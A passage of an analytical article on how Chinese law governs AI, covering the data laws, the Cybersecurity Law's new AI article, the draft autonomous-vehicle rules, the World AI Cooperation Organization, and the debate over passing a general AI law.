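The Personal Information Protection Law has the most specific rules. It covers "automated decision-making", which means using computer programs to assess someone's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and then make a decision. A company that does this must be open about it and treat people fairly, and may not use it to charge customers unreasonably different prices. If it uses automated decisions for marketing, it must offer an option that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. People can demand an explanation of any automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and can reject such a decision if software alone made it.

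Regulators can enforce these duties by fining a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover for serious violations. The rules apply to simple scoring formulas as well as neural networks, so they cover AI without being limited to it. The law names AI once, in a provision that makes the national internet regulator responsible for organising special rules on personal information in new technologies such as facial recognition and AI.

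The Data Security Law applies to AI less directly. It requires organisations to protect the data they handle, and those with "important data" must assess the risks regularly. Developers of new data technologies must respect social morality and ethics. These duties apply when an AI company collects and stores training data, but they have little effect on what its finished model does.

The revised Science and Technology Progress Law requires research institutes, universities and companies to review the ethics of their research, including work on AI, though it has no chapter on AI.

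Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that the two data laws and the Cybersecurity Law already provide fairly specific rules for AI. They are fairly specific about personal data, but much less so about harms that don't involve it.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The drafters added the AI article to the Cybersecurity Law amendment late in the process. When the Standing Committee first reviewed the amendment in September 2025, it was mainly about penalties. The amendment then received 162 public comments, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). On 23 October Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, announced that the next draft would include an article on AI, as CCTV News reported in *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). Wang said the drafters had made this and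 other changes in response to the views they received.

The new draft went to the Standing Committee on 24 October and became law four days later. That left no time for the usual 30-day comment period, so the public had no formal opportunity to comment on the article's wording. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026.

Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic research in AI and the development of key technologies such as algorithms. The state will also promote training data resources and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Another provision encourages using AI to improve cybersecurity, as the Library of Congress notes in *China* (2026).

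Wang called the article a "provision of principle" (原则性规定). It places duties on the state, not on companies. It doesn't define a dangerous system, require a developer to test one or set a deadline for writing ethical norms. A regulator would need a more detailed rule before it could penalise a company for an unsafe model.

The law firm Haynes Boone calls the amendment the strictest yet to the Cybersecurity Law. The amendment raised the maximum fine for operators of critical information infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan, and for other network operators from 100,000 to 2 million. The higher maximums apply when a failure to meet cybersecurity duties has grave consequences, such as a large data leak. An AI company that runs an online service could face such a fine for poor security, but not for failing to comply with Article 20.

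The article still has some legal value. Zhi describes it as a firm legal basis for making AI trustworthy and controllable, and ministries can cite it when they write detailed rules. But the older Personal Information Protection Law, which barely mentions AI, gives people more rights they can enforce against a company.

### Rules for autonomous vehicles

The most detailed AI provisions under Zhao are in a bill that has not yet passed, a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law submitted by the State Council. The Standing Committee began reviewing it on 25 August 2026, at a meeting chaired by Zhao, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The draft has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, which it defines as vehicles that can do all of the driving under the conditions they were designed for. Vehicles that only assist the driver remain under the ordinary rules, as do autonomous vehicles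 when the self-driving function is off.

The chapter follows a vehicle from approval to investigation after a crash:

- Before a manufacturer or importer can get a licence for a model, an accredited body must test whether the vehicle obeys traffic rules.
- The company must make sure that the autonomous function cannot be switched on outside its design conditions.
- If a vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer answers for the violation.
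- After a crash, police can retrieve the vehicle's data, and the company must cooperate.
- If regulators find a safety risk, they can order the company to suspend the system, and they can require recalls and repairs.

A company can contest responsibility for a violation, but it must prove that the autonomous function was not the cause, as MLex notes in *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). This matters because the company has far better access to the software and its records than the police do. The chapter requires compulsory insurance and leaves the details to the State Council, but it has no separate rule on who pays a crash victim when software was driving, so general rules on fault and defective products would apply.

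The chapter grew out of a much smaller proposal. Government agencies published drafts for comment in 2015 and 2021, and the second included one provision on testing and using automated vehicles, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). Lawmakers also had practical experience to draw on. By August 2026 China had opened more than 57,000 km of road to testing and demonstration, and test vehicles had driven over 220 million km, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026).

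The draft was open for public comment until 26 September. It was not among the ten bills at the Standing Committee's next session, which ended on 6 November. NPC Observer expects three reviews in all, so the law would pass in 2027 at the earliest.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, had signed it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

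Zhao presided over the vote and spoke about the agreement afterwards, as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). He said the agreement was consistent with the basic principles of Chinese law, and that ratifying it would help the parties build political trust, agree on policy and cooperate in practice, and promote a "fair and reasonable" system of global AI governance.

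These are among Zhao's most direct public remarks on AI, but they concern diplomacy. Zhao did not link the agreement to a domestic AI law in the remarks Xinhua published. Ratification approves China's part in founding an organisation but does not by itself set safety requirements for Chinese developers.

None of the ten bills at that session was an AI law. The Standing Committee passed five, including laws on the Antarctic and cross-border corruption, and gave the other five a first or second review. It usually meets again in late December.

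### Replies to deputies who asked for an AI law

Deputies asked for an AI law in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Changhao (2024) explains in *January 2024* that the NPC has not acted directly on a deputies' proposal in decades. It sends each proposal to a special committee, which consults ministries and other bodies and reports to the Standing Committee near the end of the year. These reports contain some of the best public information on drafting.

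In 2023 Fang Lan and other deputies proposed a law to protect human rights, regulate AI ethics and set up a supervision system. The Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee replied that cabinet agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and on liability for harm. It promised to urge them to draft faster, so that an AI law could enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe".

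In 2024, Fang Yan and others argued instead for a law that would strengthen protection of state secrets and prevent espionage using AI. This time the committee revealed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had produced a "framework draft" in February 2025, according to Changhao (2025). The committee was also doing its own research.

In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao found no meaningful update on the AI law in the replies for 2025. The framework draft is therefore the last known drafting milestone in these reports. It is unclear whether the science ministry still leads the work, since the officials who promised faster legislation in 2026 came from the justice ministry and the state planning commission.

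The committee's answers on AI were still fairly encouraging by the standards of these reports, since it accepted the aim of a law and asked for faster drafting. When deputies asked for a law on computer chips in 2024, the planning commission questioned whether one was necessary or feasible, and the responsible committee agreed. In 2025, regulators responded to a proposed law on the low-altitude economy by saying that the industry was still moving out of its exploratory stage and that other countries had no mature experience to learn from.

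Other legislative projects can get much further once a draft exists. In 2023, four proposals called for changes to the Road Traffic Safety Law, and the NPC's Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee replied that a revision was already in the legislature's plans. The State Council submitted the bill less than three years later.

The Antarctic law, also missing from the current five-year plan, is a closer comparison. In 2023 the responsible committee suggested that the law came under the plan's general aim of improving laws on foreign affairs. The committee had already finished a draft during Li's term, and the Standing Committee passed the law in November 2026. The lack of a finished draft is probably a greater obstacle to an AI law than the law's absence from the plan.

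### The notice of June 2025

In June 2025 a notice on the NPC's website seemed to show that the Standing Committee had begun work on an AI bill. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, attributes the announcement to the Standing Committee and gives the law's status as "under deliberation".

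The notice concerned a proposal from deputies. On the same day, 17 June, *Legal Daily* reported on its front page that several deputies had proposed an AI law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*. The Chinese word for such a proposal, 议案, can also mean "motion" or "bill". Special committees were due to answer that year's five proposals for an AI law some months later.

The legislature's plans also rule out the stronger reading, since neither the 2025 plan nor the 2026 plan named an AI bill.

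### Why officials and scholars favour waiting

Wang Hongyu, head of research at the Legislative Affairs Commission, gave the fullest official explanation in a speech in July 2024. Wang accepted that AI created problems of copyright, liability, data security and ethics, but warned against exaggerating them. According to Geopolitechs's summary of the speech, Wang argued that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. Wang also drew a lesson from Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles. Critics blame the act for holding back the British car industry.

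Wang proposed handling AI in steps. Courts and lawmakers should first interpret existing law to deal with new problems, such as the use of copyrighted work to train models. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular uses. Where a problem needed a statute, the legislature could pass a short law or amend an existing one. A general AI law should cover issues common to the whole field.

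The Standing Committee's later acts fit this approach. It amended the Cybersecurity Law and took up a chapter on vehicles after years of road tests. This is good evidence that the legislature has been following a policy of gradual regulation rather than neglecting AI. But the approach did not exclude a general law, since the State Council still had a draft AI law in its annual plan when Wang spoke.

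In March 2026, Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee and of its Constitution and Law Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a problem for the whole world and had to balance regulation with safeguards while helping the industry develop steadily. He said that "at which level" and in what form to legislate still needed study.

That last remark is more informative than the appeal to balance. Rules in China can be statutes, cabinet regulations or ministry rules, among other forms, and a senior legislator was still treating the choice among them as open three years after the State Council first listed an AI law. The need for balance explains why drafting is difficult, but not how long it takes. The Standing Committee faced a similar conflict between business and privacy in the Personal Information Protection Law, which it passed in 2021.

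Zhi, a scholar who does not speak for the legislature, made a more detailed case in the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. Zhi argued that AI has such varied uses that rules for particular fields can be more precise, while a law covering everything may end up as empty principles. Zhi added that court cases and local experiments can show what works before the legislature writes a national law.

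Zhi set out three conditions for that law. Lawmakers need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how current regulation works. The aims are sensible, but none has a clear test. AI changes quickly enough that lawmakers could say for many years that they did not yet understand it, and Zhi did not suggest who should decide how much understanding is enough.

The approach works best where a product has an identifiable maker and an existing regulator, as a car does. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that the same person might use for medical questions, legal advice and programming. China regulates generative AI, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media mainly through ministry rules. Zhi himself wants the legislature to eventually move some of these rules, including those on algorithm registration and safety assessment, into higher-level law, and to define the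 responsibilities of developers, providers and users.

After Wang's speech, the newsletter Geopolitechs predicted that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years. This was its own inference, as Wang gave no date. The prediction has held so far.

### The case for acting sooner

Deputies who want a law now mostly object that the rules are scattered. Li Shiliang, a deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, told Global Times that current rules were "fragmented" and responded to one problem at a time, and that China lacked a higher-level law setting out general principles, basic institutions and a division of powers among regulators. Nick Chan, a deputy and lawyer from Hong Kong, told China Daily that legislation could provide consistent standards and turn the courts' experience into good practice.

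This argument has merit because field-by-field rules can't easily settle who is in charge when a system crosses several fields, and they can't guarantee that a company faces similar duties for similar risks. An extra article in the Cybersecurity Law doesn't solve either problem.

Scholars have also drafted general AI laws. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). Another group's draft, published in March 2024, included supervision of developers, penalties and special attention to "critical AI", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). Neither text has official status, and neither group needed agreement from ministries with competing responsibilities. The drafts weaken the claim that a general law is too difficult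 to write, but they do not show that such a law would work well.

By 2024 most Chinese scholars in the debate favoured faster legislation but still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules, according to the editors' introduction to Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues' *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of essays on an AI law.

The two sides disagree less about what a law should contain than about when to pass it. Li Shiliang wants a law that sets general principles and divides responsibilities, while Wang said that a general law should deal with common, fundamental issues and leave particular uses to other rules. The legislature could pass such a framework, keep it short, and continue to regulate vehicles, data and other fields separately. It would still have to decide which regulator leads and what developers owe to people harmed by their systems. Without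 firm answers to both questions, the framework would add little to Article 20.
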